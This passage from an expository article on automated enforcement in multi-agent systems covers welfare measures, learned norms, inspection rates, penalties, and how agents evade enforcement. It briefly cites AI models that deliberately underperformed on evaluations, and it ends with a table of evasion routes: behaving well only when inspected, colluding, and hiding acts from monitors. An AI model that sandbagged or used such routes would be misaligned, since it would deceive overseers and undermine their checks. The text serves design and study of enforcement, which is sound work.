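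An enforcer that waits for the result doesn't need to forecast it, but the result depends partly on luck. Even if the agents keep the patch at three apples, it has about a 5% chance of growing nothing for 60 steps. An enforcer that treated a poor harvest as proof of defection would penalise agents for bad luck and for each other's picks, which would raise the false-penalty rate.

Someone also has to choose how to measure the group's performance. Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number adequately describes how a group is doing in their game, and use four. Efficiency is the total reward. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, which is later if the apples last. Peace is how often agents are free to act, since an agent can fire a beam that removes another for 25 steps.

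These measures moved in different directions as the learners trained. In the first 900 or so episodes, the agents got better at finding apples and stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. Then they harvested so well that the stock collapsed in every episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they discovered that removing a rival left more apples for themselves. Fighting spread, fewer agents harvested at once, and the stock recovered. Efficiency ended slightly above its original level, while peace kept falling. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

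An enforcer that aimed only to maximise the group's total would allow the fighting, and one that penalised every use of the beam might bring back the collapse. Equality can also conflict with a high total. In McKee and colleagues' version of the orchard, populations of selfish learners collected about 588 points per episode in total. Populations whose reward function favoured the other players' gains collected about 1,553, but a small proportion of the agents collected most of this.

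A reasonable compromise is to use the welfare measures in a simulation to choose a rule, and then to enforce that rule. Somebody who knows the growth rates can work out that leaving three apples is best, and the enforcer then only has to count apples. The agents can predict which actions will be penalized, and the penalties don't depend on luck. But if the simulation leaves out something important, the rule will be bad even if the enforcer applies it accurately.

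### Written rules and the cases they leave out

People usually write their rules down, and written rules have gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward function a designer gives an AI system to a contract. They think contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete", meaning that they don't specify what the parties should do in every situation. The same applies to an enforcer's rulebook.

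The rule of leaving three apples already has two gaps. In a patch with room for only three, it forbids all harvesting, although agents could keep two apples there and pick about five per 1,000 steps. Just before the game ends, it wastes the last three apples in every patch. A careful author can add an exception for each case but has to think of the case first.

Contracts between people work despite their gaps because an outside structure helps fill them. A court, for example, can ask what the parties would have wanted in a case they never discussed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI that can replicate the way people connect a contract to that structure. An enforcer built on a large language model might fill gaps much as a court does, since it can read a rule together with a statement of its purpose. If a road closure makes every lorry late, the enforcer could infer that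 a rule against unused loading slots wasn't meant to apply that day.

However, it would fill the gaps partly from its training text, which may be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* raises this problem for systems that learn social norms from collections such as children's stories, because stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect parenting norms that are now out of fashion.

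Interpretation also makes penalties harder to predict. Before launch, a builder can give several people the same hard cases and see how often they agree. If careful people disagree on a fifth of them, an enforcer can't be 95% accurate in any meaningful sense, and the rule needs rewriting before anyone tunes the enforcer.

### Learning from labelled defectors

Researchers have also tried to let machines learn the standard. The main simulations, from 2019 to 2022, used small neural networks that learned each game from scratch. Their numbers don't predict how an LLM agent would behave, but the simulations show where a learned standard can go wrong.

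Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, combined a detector of defectors with a boycott. They assumed that no police were available and that 80% of the agents already complied. In their first game, five agents collected apples from trees under a regulation that nobody may take more than three at a time. Four agents obeyed and one could take up to five. A simple count was enough to catch the defector. Each of the other agents then learned from a changed reward, its own harvest minus $B$ times the average harvest of the flagged agents. A larger $B$ gave them more reason to obstruct the defector. When all five complied, each harvested 984.7 on average, and the table compares the defector's harvest with that figure.

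| Boycott strength $B$ | Harvest of the defector | Defector's gain over complying | Average harvest of the four compliant agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,063.3 | 78.6 | 976.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,013.9 | 29.2 | 963.8 |
| 1.0 | 891.7 | −93.0 | 949.5 |
| 1.5 | 871.7 | −113.0 | 948.6 |
| 2.0 | 818.0 | −166.7 | 909.9 |

Breaking the regulation therefore paid without a boycott, and stopped paying somewhere between $B = 0.5$ and $B = 1$.

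The second game had a regulation that nobody could check by counting. It required agents to use a reward function that makes them less greedy, and an agent's reward function isn't visible from outside. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 records of what an agent had earned over time, half from agents that followed the regulation and half from agents that didn't. They trained a neural network on four fifths of the records and tested it on the rest. The network recognised violators with high accuracy, and did better the longer the record it saw. (The price of a longer record is a later penalty.)

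The researchers could train the detector because they had built the agents and knew which ones were violators. Outside a simulation, somebody has to label the examples first. A detector can then apply that person's judgement to many new cases, including ones where the violation is hard to see, but the labels still determine what counts as a violation.

The experiment also didn't test whether the regulation was a good one, and the boycott would have enforced a pointless regulation just as well. According to the table, the five agents together harvested about 4,967 apples with one unpunished defector, 4,924 when everyone complied, and 4,690 with a boycott of strength 1. The difference between the first two totals may be noise, but there is no sign that the regulation increased the harvest. In a ten-agent version, two agents got 844 apples each when both broke the rule and 728 each when both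 obeyed it. Sun and colleagues reply that the regulation protects the resource in the long run. That may be true of real forests and fisheries, but their 1,000-step episodes don't show it.

They also left open how detection errors would affect the boycott. Their agents would shun a wrongly flagged cooperator just as they shun a defector, so the gap between the hit rate and the false-penalty rate matters here too.

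### Learning from what the group punishes

If nobody can supply labels, the agents' own reactions to each other might serve instead. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) assumes that every agent can see every punishment, as if all drivers could see a record of who honked at whom. Each agent trains a classifier on this record to predict whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent then receives a small bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier predicts the group would punish, and a penalty twice that size for punishing behaviour that it predicts the group wouldn't.

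One of the two test games has berries in three colours. The more berries of one colour the agents plant, the faster that colour grows, so they do best by settling on a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. All of them would also rather eat than plant. With the classifier, groups came closer to a single colour and earned more, even after subtracting losses from punishment. Total punishment hardly changed in this game, so the improvement must have come from punishing different behaviour.

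Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If a few agents plant blue early on and punish those who don't help, the classifiers learn to label blue as approved, and the agents keep planting it. A blue berry is worth 1 to every agent, while a red one is worth 2 to half of the agents and 1 to the rest, so a group that settles on blue gives up a third of the value it could have had from each berry. In this model, an act counts as a transgression only if the group has punished it before. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that some games might lead their agents only to harmful or unfair norms.

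An enforcer using this method would face two more problems. The classifier's input is a single image, so it can only learn norms about something visible. In both games an agent changes colour according to what it last planted or cleaned, and turns grey after eating, which makes a free rider easy to spot. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a fixed period. When they let training continue in the other test game, which is about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose sharply and then fell back. They aren't sure why, but it may be that once agents stop misbehaving, the classifier gets no new examples of misbehaviour and loses its ability to recognise it. Stopping the training prevents this, but the classifier then can't adapt if the group's needs change.

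A vote among the people the agents work for would at least have ruled out blue. Half of them would vote for red and half for green, so the vote would be tied, but nobody would have a reason to vote for blue. Voters could compare a few simulated outcomes and choose the one they like best, without saying which actions are right. Voting can also settle how many apples peace or equality is worth, which no simulation can determine. But a majority may choose an outcome that treats a minority badly, and somebody has to turn the winning outcome into a rule the enforcer can apply to single actions.

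### Practice on arbitrary rules

A rule can be useful to agents that don't know the reason for it. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put eight learners at a time in a field with 24 types of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points. One type was poisonous, and an agent that ate it got only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. The delay was so long that learners without a rule never found out which type was poisonous.

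In another condition, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent by changing the colour other agents saw it as. Any agent that was punished lost 35 points. The punisher gained 15 points if its target was marked and lost 20 if it wasn't. The learners became good at punishing marked agents before they began to avoid the berry. They could learn to avoid it without understanding that it was poisonous, because the rule already singled out agents that ate it.

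In a third condition, the groups also had a taboo on a harmless berry. This arbitrary taboo made them better at avoiding the poisonous berry. Some groups with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing agents at random, while groups with both taboos didn't. The researchers' explanation is that agents have to learn how to enforce and comply with rules, and a second rule gives them more practice. Koster and colleagues draw the same conclusion in the 2022 paper, which shares four of its six authors with the earlier one.

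In the 2020 experiment, the groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more only in the middle stages of learning, because needless punishment reduces earnings. The environment supplied both the rules and the marks, so the experiment doesn't show how to find a good rule. The lesson for a builder is that an enforcer needs regular examples of violations to stay accurate. Staged violations can provide these without anyone punishing harmless behaviour, and they might also help a classifier like Vinitsky and colleagues' keep recognising behaviour it has suppressed.

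### When the agents know more than the enforcer

In the berry field, whoever wrote the rule knew more than the agents, but capable agents may well know more than the rule's writer. At the shared warehouse, only the companies' agents know how many slots they need, and they may also be better than the enforcer at working out how their bookings affect everyone else.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study what a designer can achieve with such agents. The designer doesn't know an agent's preferences, available actions or information, but has a belief about how likely each combination is. The designer commits in advance to a schedule of rewards. The agent makes a report, the designer's mechanism replies with a recommendation, and the agent then receives its private information and acts. Its reward can depend on its report, its action and the true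 state of the world.

The central assumption is that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. For example, a strong chess program can lose on purpose, but a weak one can't play like a strong one. Under this assumption, Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle, so the designer loses nothing by considering only schemes in which agents report honestly and follow the recommendation. The rewards must make honesty and obedience worthwhile together, because an agent could otherwise lie about what it is and then disobey the recommendation it receives as a result. Since agents can't fake capabilities, the designer only has to deter lies in which an agent claims capabilities it actually has.

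A test of capabilities helps only when the troublesome agents are the less capable ones. Suppose some companies at the warehouse have fast unloading crews and others have slow ones, and the enforcer can test a crew by asking it to unload a lorry in 20 minutes. If the slow crews are the hoarders, the enforcer can offer five slots to crews that pass and two to crews that fail. The slow crews would like five, but they can't pass. If the fast crews are the hoarders, the enforcer would want to give them two slots and the slow crews five. But then a fast crew can get five by dawdling during the test, so the enforcer might as well set one limit for everybody.

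Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern in a model where agents differ in capability and in how far their aims are from the designer's. If more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's, the designer does as well as if it knew each agent's capability and aims. If more capable agents have aims further from the designer's, asking agents for information doesn't help, and the designer can do no better than offer them all the same set of permitted actions. The designer therefore needs to know in advance which case holds. That is an open question for current AI systems, and Bergemann and colleagues point to models that have deliberately underperformed on evaluations.

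The number of slots an agent really needs is harder to find out, because no test can prove it and any agent can claim any need. The enforcer may be able to do without it. In the model, the best action is some number $\theta$ that only the agent knows. The agent's payoff is $-(a-\theta-b)^2$, where $a$ is its action and $b$ is its bias, so left to itself it chooses $a = \theta + b$. Suppose the enforcer knows $b$ but not $\theta$, and charges the agent $2b$ for each unit of $a$. The agent now maximises

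$$-(a-\theta-b)^2 - 2ba,$$

and the maximum is at $a = \theta$, which is the right action.

For example, suppose an agent needs six slots but would like two more than it needs. Without a charge, it books eight. If the enforcer charges it 4 per slot, it books six. If its need rises to nine, the same charge leads it to book nine, so the enforcer doesn't have to know that the need has changed. But it does have to know the bias, the number of extra slots the agent would like. If the enforcer believes the bias is 1 when it is 2, it charges too little, and the agent books one slot too many whatever its need.

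Bergemann and colleagues suggest that a weaker AI system could observe a stronger one's bias, for instance by reading its reasoning, and choose the stronger system's rewards accordingly. The weaker system may be biased too, but they show that the designer can restrict the reward schedules available to it so that both systems still do what the designer wants, even if the designer doesn't know either bias.

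Agents can also inform on each other. If agents of different types hold different beliefs about the rest of the group, the designer can bring about any outcome by asking each agent about the others and scoring the answers for accuracy. This result requires rewards that cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit, so it wouldn't carry over to an enforcer with a cap on its payments, such as the 2018 planner.

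These results are theoretical and rest on strong assumptions. The enforcer must keep to its schedule even when it would like to use what an agent has revealed to restrict that agent further, because agents that expect such restrictions will hide what they can do. Each agent must behave as if it had stable preferences. Its test results must also reflect its own ability, since an agent that has seen the test beforehand or gets help from a stronger agent can fake a capability. Bergemann and colleagues hope their examples will lead to empirical work but call them deliberately stylised. For instance, the charge of $2b$ per slot is exactly right only because the agent's loss grows with the square of its distance from the number of slots it wants.

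## Setting the penalty and the rate of inspection

An enforcer with a workable standard of conduct still has to decide how often to check actions against it and how much to take from an agent that fails. Checking rarely and penalising heavily saves resources, because each check uses some and writing a larger penalty into the rules does not. But agents have to find out about the penalty somehow, and an enforcer that keeps finding nothing wrong has a reason to stop checking.

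### Rare checks and heavy penalties

In *Crime and punishment*, Becker (1968) treated law enforcement as a problem in which the public chooses how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of a conviction, and what size and form the punishment should take. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, explains that because fighting crime is costly too, the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss need not be zero.

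The inspection rate, $p$, is the probability that the enforcer examines a given action. If an inspection always gives the right answer, the enforcer penalises a defector with probability $p$ and never penalises a cooperator, so the condition for deterrence becomes

$$pF > g.$$

If inspections miss a fifth of defections, a required inspection rate of 25% rises to about 31%. With a temptation of 1, an enforcer that inspects half of all actions needs a penalty above 2, and one that inspects 1% needs a penalty above 100. If each inspection costs 0.2, inspecting half of all actions costs 100 per 1,000 actions, while inspecting 1% costs 2.

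The same figures show when enforcement isn't worth having. In the 2018 Prisoner's Dilemma, each defection lowers the group's total payoff by 2. Each inspection takes away 0.2, so inspecting a quarter of all actions takes away an average of 0.05 per action, which is well worth it if everyone would otherwise defect. If each inspection took away more than 8 at that rate, the group would be better off letting everyone defect.

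In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed a way to train AI systems when bad behavior is very rarely detected. Suppose an overseer wants an agent to write original essays, but the library the agent could copy from is too large to search in full. The overseer compares each essay with a few books chosen at random. If it finds copying, it penalizes the agent with a negative reward inversely proportional to the chance of finding it. Saunders quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in 1789 that punishment must grow "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". If the overseer has one chance in 1,000 of picking the right book, the penalty has to be more than 1,000 times what the agent gains by copying.

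In principle, any chance of detection above zero is enough. But the proposal assumes that the agent correctly models how the overseer calculates its reward, and a learner that only adjusts to the rewards it has received has no such model.

### What a learner finds out

If the enforcer catches 1% of defections, a learner that has defected 50 times has about a 60% chance of never having been penalized ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$), and in that case all its experience suggests that defecting carries no penalty.

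A commenter raised this problem in the discussion of *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If detection is rarer than one in a billion, the penalty will never appear in training, and the result will be the same agent as if there were no penalty. More generally, the commenter wrote, a learner needs about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples of an action $a$ to learn its average reward to within $\epsilon$. $\mathrm{Var}(R \mid a)$ is the variance of the reward, a measure of how much it varies from one occasion to the next. A penalty that arrives with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)F^2$, so rare, heavy penalties have a much larger variance than frequent, light ones with the same average.

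In the table, every row has an average penalty of 2 per defection, twice the temptation. The last column applies the commenter's formula with $\epsilon = 0.5$.

| Inspection rate | Penalty | Cost of inspecting 1,000 actions | Chance of no penalty in 50 defections | Defections needed to learn the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 100 | practically 0 | 16 |
| 25% | 8 | 50 | practically 0 | 48 |
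| 10% | 20 | 20 | 0.5% | 144 |
| 1% | 200 | 2 | 60% | 1,584 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.2 | 95% | 15,984 |

Cutting the inspection rate from 50% to 10% saves 80 in inspections and still lets the learner discover the penalty fairly soon. Cutting it from 10% to 1% saves only another 18, but the learner then needs about eleven times as many defections to discover the penalty, and each one harms the group.

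Learners that do incur a rare penalty also misjudge the average loss from defecting. With a 1% chance of being caught each time, about three learners in ten will have been caught exactly once after 50 defections. They have gained 50 and lost 200, so the average loss per defection appears to be 3, when it is really 1. A group of identical learners would split into a majority that defects freely and a minority that is far too cautious.

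One remedy is to let learners share their experience. If 20 learners pool their records after 50 defections each, the combined record of 1,000 defections will almost certainly include at least one penalty. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a public record of punishments, which could serve this purpose if the learners also trained on other agents' rewards.

Another remedy, raised in the discussion of Saunders's proposal, is to show the agent examples of copying and the rewards they would earn. The critic replied that the agent might then learn only that those particular kinds of copying bring a penalty. This matters most for a defection nobody has thought of yet, because there would be no example of it to show.

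### Announcing the penalty

An LLM agent can read that the enforcer inspects 1% of actions and takes 200 from a defector, and work out that defecting loses 1 on average. The discussion of Saunders's proposal includes a similar argument in its defence, that a sufficiently intelligent agent never needs to see a penalty because it can calculate the expected value. The critic objected that a reinforcement learner only comes to care about penalties through training, so training has to include large ones. Both can be right, since an agent might learn from many small losses to avoid losing points and then apply this to a large loss it has only read about. Whether it would do so reliably needs to be tested.

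The agent also has to believe the announcement. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that the enforcer means what it says and a 20% chance that it never inspects anything. Its expected penalty is then 1.6, which is enough to deter it. Its confidence will fall each time it sees another agent defect without a penalty. After about 138 unpunished defections, its confidence will be down to 50%, and the expected penalty will only equal the temptation. Even if the enforcer is honest, there is a one in four chance that 138 defections in a row escape inspection. The enforcer can prevent this loss of confidence by publishing evidence of its inspections, including those that find nothing wrong.

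The enforcer also has to be able to collect the penalty. If an agent's owner has put down a deposit of 20 and can avoid paying anything more, an announced penalty of 200 deters only as much as a penalty of 20, and the enforcer has to inspect more than 5% of actions. The planner of 2018 could take at most 3 from a player, so if it had inspected only some moves, it would have had to inspect more than a third of them. The inspection rate must therefore exceed $g/F$, where $F$ is the largest penalty the enforcer can collect.

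Heavy penalties can also deter agents from valuable actions when they aren't sure whether those actions are forbidden. Saunders gives the example of an agent that can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. An essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident, so the agent may choose the blog post even if people would value the Shakespeare essay more. The agent will also prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden, which makes the overseer's work harder.

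The proposal sets a larger penalty for copying that is harder to detect. A commenter pointed out that an agent afraid of accidentally matching a rare book might therefore deliberately copy a famous one, because the penalty for obvious copying is small. The reply was that the agent would still do better by producing nothing, and that the overseer would at least notice the failure.

### The inspection game

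So far the inspection rate has been fixed. In practice the enforcer decides repeatedly whether to inspect, and its gain from inspecting depends on what the agents do. Suppose $g = 1$ and $F = 4$, an inspection lowers the enforcer's payoff by 0.2, and each defector it catches raises that payoff by 1. The table shows the payoffs to the agent and the enforcer, relative to cooperation without an inspection.

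| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer inspects | agent 0, enforcer −0.2 | agent −3, enforcer 0.8 |
| Enforcer doesn't inspect | agent 0, enforcer 0 | agent 1, enforcer 0 |

No combination of fixed choices is stable. If the enforcer never inspects, the agent defects. The enforcer then gains by inspecting, so it starts to, and the agent starts to cooperate. But inspecting an agent that cooperates costs money and gains the enforcer nothing, so the enforcer stops, and the agent defects again.

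The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. If the enforcer inspects with probability $p$, an agent that defects gets $1 - 4p$ on average, which is zero when $p = 25\%$. If agents defect with probability $q$, the enforcer gains $q - 0.2$ on average from an inspection, which is zero when $q = 20\%$. So in equilibrium the enforcer inspects a quarter of all actions and agents defect a fifth of the time.

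Doubling the penalty to 8 lowers the agent's break-even point to 12.5%, so the enforcer saves money by inspecting half as often. But agents still defect 20% of the time, because that rate depends only on the enforcer's costs and gains. Reducing defection to 10% would require halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the enforcer's gain from catching a defector.

This result depends on the enforcer being free to choose whether to inspect each action. If it can commit to inspecting 26% of actions, whatever it finds, agents do worse by defecting, so self-interested agents stop. The inspections lower the group's payoff by about 0.05 per action. If each defection lowers it by 2, defecting a fifth of the time lowers it by 0.4 per action, so the group is much better off with the commitment.

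Once everyone cooperates, an enforcer whose income comes from catching defectors pays for inspections and gets nothing back. It would rather inspect less, and agents that expect this will go back to defecting. An enforcer that cares only about the group would have much the same problem in a single round, because an inspection can't undo a defection that has already happened. Inspections help because agents expect them, so the enforcer has to be bound to an inspection rate before the agents act.

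An automated enforcer may be easier to hold to a fixed inspection rate than a human one. A builder can set the rate in the enforcer's code, let a random number decide which actions it inspects, and pay for the inspections from a separate budget. The random number has to stay secret until the agents have acted, but the rate should be public so that agents or their owners can check that the enforcer keeps to it. In 1,000 actions, an enforcer that keeps to 26% will inspect about 260, give or take about 14, while one that has slipped to 20% will inspect about 200. Whoever runs the enforcer should judge it by whether it carried out the inspections, since a low number of catches may mean that it is deterring violations.

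### Patrols that drivers can predict

An enforcer can keep its rate of inspection fixed while varying the pattern of inspections. *Speed Traps and Ticket Dodging* (Nunes, Godoy and Gini, 2013) simulates police units that choose where to stand on a road network and drivers that choose where to speed. It uses a game without commitment because real drivers don't know the police's plan before deciding how fast to drive.

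On a grid with 16 junctions, twelve drivers faced six police units over 30,000 rounds. Drivers that used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, averaged about 0.8 points when the police took random positions. Against police that never moved, they averaged about 1.6, because they learned to slow down where they had received tickets and speed everywhere else. Against police that moved towards places with more speeders, the drivers' scores rose and fell in cycles, as one would expect from the inspection game.

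The comparison somewhat favours random patrols, because the random units could jump to any free junction while the adaptive ones could only move to a neighbouring one. Another type of driver, which sometimes sped past places where it had already received a ticket, did poorly even against police that stayed put. Still, a builder has good reason to choose inspections at random, because random inspections have no pattern for agents to learn.

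### Who pays for enforcement

If the agents enforce the rules themselves, whoever punishes a defector bears the burden while everyone benefits. Each agent would therefore rather leave the punishing to others, so punishment is itself a social dilemma. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes two approaches that researchers have studied. Agents can also punish those who fail to punish, but then somebody has to punish those who fail to do that, and so on without end. Alternatively, everyone can pay into a fund before the game starts, which makes it obvious who hasn't paid even if nobody has defected yet.

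One disadvantage of a fund is that its members pay even when there is nothing to punish, while peers who punish each other directly would spend nothing at such times. But regular payments also make it possible to commit to inspections, because the money is there whether or not they catch anyone. At the shared warehouse, for instance, each company could pay a fee before its agent may book loading slots.

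Dasgupta and Musolesi's own experiment shows how much depends on who covers the punisher's loss. Five learners, each made up of small neural networks, played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, agents could punish. In direct punishment, a player punishes its own partner, and in third-party punishment, an agent outside the game punishes one of the players. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3, but the environment gave a reward to an agent that punished a defector.

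When the payment for punishing a defector was 7, the punisher ended up 3 worse off. The learners didn't learn to punish, and no population came to cooperate, although a good reputation could have brought punishers better partners. When the payment was 12, the punisher ended up 2 better off, and every population came to cooperate. The payment came from outside the group, so a builder copying this arrangement has to supply it.

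With the larger payment, third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment but a lower total reward. Punishing a defector changes the total by $12 - 10 - 3 = -1$. Punishing a cooperator brings no payment, so the group loses 13. Direct punishers saw many defectors during a long period of high defection and learned to punish only them. Third-party punishers reduced defection early and kept punishing some cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that third-party punishers may have seen too few defectors to learn to tell them from cooperators. Populations that used both kinds of punishment cooperated the most and had the lowest total reward.

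A payment for each catch also has the weakness that the inspection game predicts. As defectors became rarer, the learners could earn less by punishing, so they punished less. Cooperation under direct punishment levelled off below what third-party punishment achieved. When agents couldn't choose their partners, cooperation also fluctuated, with defection rising as punishment fell and then falling as punishment rose.

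### Enforcement that follows the level of defection

Many institutions tighten enforcement when defection spreads and relax it when most people cooperate. *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (Ke, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of enforcement in a large population whose members gradually switch to whichever behaviour earns more. Each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. A lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 0.6. The enforcer takes a share $\beta$ of what a defector gains from exploiting a cooperator, and the cooperator receives a fraction $\eta$ of the amount taken. Ke and colleagues describe $\eta$ as a measure of how well the sanctions are targeted, though in these payoffs it works as compensation.

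The enforcer raises $\beta$ while defectors are in the majority and lowers it while cooperators are. The results depend on $\eta$:

- At 0.2, universal defection is stable even with $\beta$ at its maximum, because a lone cooperator still loses 0.2 after compensation.
- At 0.4, cooperation and punishment rise and fall in turn.
- At 0.6, they also go round in cycles, and the size of the cycles depends on where the population started.
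- At 0.8, the population settles down with half its members cooperating and $\beta$ at 4/9.

Even the stable case isn't much of a success, since half the population still defects. The reason is in the enforcer's own rule. In general $\beta$ stops changing when the share of cooperators is

$$x^* = \frac{1}{1+\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the weight the enforcer gives to cooperators when it decides whether to relax. Neither the temptation nor the loss from being exploited appears in this formula. With $\theta = 1$ the enforcer relaxes as soon as cooperators are in the majority, so it never gets far beyond a majority. If it relaxed only when cooperators outnumbered defectors by more than nine to one ($\theta = 1/9$), the same model would settle at 90% cooperation, with $\beta$ at about 0.49. As in the inspection game, the enforcer's willingness to ease off determines how much defection remains.

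Stable behaviour can also be worse than unstable behaviour. *Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists’ Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* compares fixed and dynamic penalties in a similar model. With fixed penalties, violations and enforcement kept fluctuating, around 38% and 83% at the lowest of three penalty levels and around 25% and 50% at the highest. With dynamic penalties both settled, but at 67% and 100% for the lowest level and 34% and 74% for the highest. The dynamic penalties made the outcome predictable, with more violations and more enforcement than the midpoints of the fluctuations. (Heavier fixed penalties did reduce violations here, unlike in the inspection game above. That would make sense if the authority gains more from a catch when the fine is larger.)

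### Concentrating a limited budget

An enforcer that can't inspect everyone often enough has to choose where to act. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) tested punishing harder where most players already cooperate, which is the opposite of the usual rule. In the simulation, players on a grid of up to 1,200 by 1,200 squares belong to overlapping groups of five. Contributors each put 1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by 2.5 and shared equally among the group. Players tend to copy neighbours who do better.

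Some contributors also pay to fine defectors. Ordinary punishers always impose the same fine. In the first version, responsive punishers double both the fine and what they pay for it when at least half of the group contributes. In the second, they do so when fewer than half contribute. With a cost of 0.4 per fine, defectors stopped dominating once the basic fine reached about 0.46 in the first version and 0.54 in the second.

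The simulations suggest why. Punishers deep inside an area of defectors use up much of their payoff on punishment and convert few neighbours, so they earn little and other players stop copying them. At the edge of a cooperative area, each defector who switches strengthens the majority, which triggers the double fine in neighbouring groups too.

The 15% lower fine that Lee and colleagues report comes from comparing the two responsive rules in populations that also contain ordinary punishers, although their summary describes it as a comparison between responsive punishment and uniform enforcement. The gap narrowed when players started in uniform blocks instead of a random mix, because the second rule's threshold dropped to about 0.51. The explanation also depends on punishers paying their own costs and dying out if they overspend, which wouldn't happen to an enforcer with its own funds.

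Such an enforcer also has a simpler reason to concentrate its inspections. Suppose it can make 10 inspections per round among 100 agents, with a temptation of 1 and a penalty of 4. If it spreads them evenly, each agent faces a 10% chance of inspection and an expected penalty of 0.4, so nobody has a reason to stop defecting. If it announces that it will inspect only 39 named agents, each of those faces a chance of nearly 26% and an expected penalty just above 1, so it does better by cooperating. The other 61 can still defect freely, so this is only a stopgap until the enforcer can make more inspections or collect a larger penalty.

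### Giving up on agents that don't respond

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried another rule for learners that punish each other at a loss to themselves. An agent starts by punishing every defection it sees. After each period, it checks whether the other agent's defections have gone down. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed, so an agent whose punishments failed in three periods out of four punishes 25% of the time. A period without further improvement doesn't count as a failure if defection is already very rare.

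The agents also have to work out what counts as a defection. Each agent trains a neural network to pick the actions by another player that would most reduce the agent's own reward. It treats an action as a defection if the network gives that action a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely, and it punishes more harmful actions more heavily. In a game about paying into a common pot, players who contributed nothing got the full penalty, those who contributed a tenth of the full amount got 79% of the penalty, and those who contributed a fifth got 70%. Grading the penalty matters because an agent that faces the same penalty for a small defection as for a large one may as well choose the large one.

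Tang and colleagues tested the method in four games, including a larger version of the Coin Game, and set the penalty in each to outweigh the gain from defecting. Their agents learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned more in total than agents trained with the comparison methods. The table shows the group's total reward for the full method and for two versions with a part removed.

| Version | Coin Game | Snow clearing | Stag hunting | Foraging |
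|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 18.96 | 439.3 |
| Punishes every detected defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 18.96 | 438.8 |
| Untrained defection detector | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 60.6 |

Adjusting the probability made almost no difference to the total. Defections become rare among learners that respond to punishment, so little punishment remains to be cut. By contrast, the method achieved very little without a trained detector. The adjustable probability helped only against programs with fixed behaviour, such as one that always defects, where it spared the punisher losses from punishments that had no effect.

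That makes sense for an agent that gives up some of its own payoff each time it punishes, but an outside enforcer shouldn't adopt it without changes. An agent that understood the rule could keep defecting through the early penalties until the enforcer gave up. With a temptation of 1 and a penalty of 4, it would only have to hold out until three quarters of the periods counted as failures. The enforcer would then punish 25% of its defections, so the average penalty per defection would be 1, the same as the gain. Tang and colleagues tested their method against fixed programs and ordinary learners, none of which could plan this. If an agent doesn't respond to penalties, it is safer to keep the rate where it is and find out why. The agent may not have noticed the penalty, may gain more from defecting than the enforcer thinks, or may be waiting for the penalties to stop.

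## Closing the ways around enforcement

In the calculations so far, only the enforcer could change the hit rate, by inspecting more often or asking for less evidence. Agents can change it too, and an agent will spend resources to do so if that leaves it better off than cooperating.

For a penalty to work, the enforcer has to see the act and know which agent did it, and the agent has to behave the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting. When the enforcer applies the penalty, it must still be able to reach the agent, and the agent must have something to lose. Other agents must not be covering for it. Agents evade enforcement by making one of these conditions fail. The table gives an example of each kind of evasion from the shared warehouse, where some companies hoard loading slots.

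| Broken link | Example | Countermeasure | Cost of the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act | The gate camera is off when slots stand empty | A second record, and penalties for gaps | Equipment, and penalties for honest breakdowns |
| Nobody knows who did it | Several companies book through one broker | Verified identities, or cancelling spare slots whoever booked them | Less privacy, and some cancelled honest bookings |
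| The agent behaves only when inspected | A company releases its spare slots on audit days | Continuous or unpredictable inspection | More inspections, or harder scheduling |
| The agent moves out of reach | A company closes its account before the penalty is due | A deposit | Honest companies tie up money too |
| Agents collude | A neighbour notices the hoarding and keeps quiet for a share | Rewards for reporting | Payments, and false reports to sort out |
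| The agent has nothing to lose | A company is about to shut down | Liability for its owner, or delayed payment | Honest companies wait for their money |

### What evasion is worth to an agent

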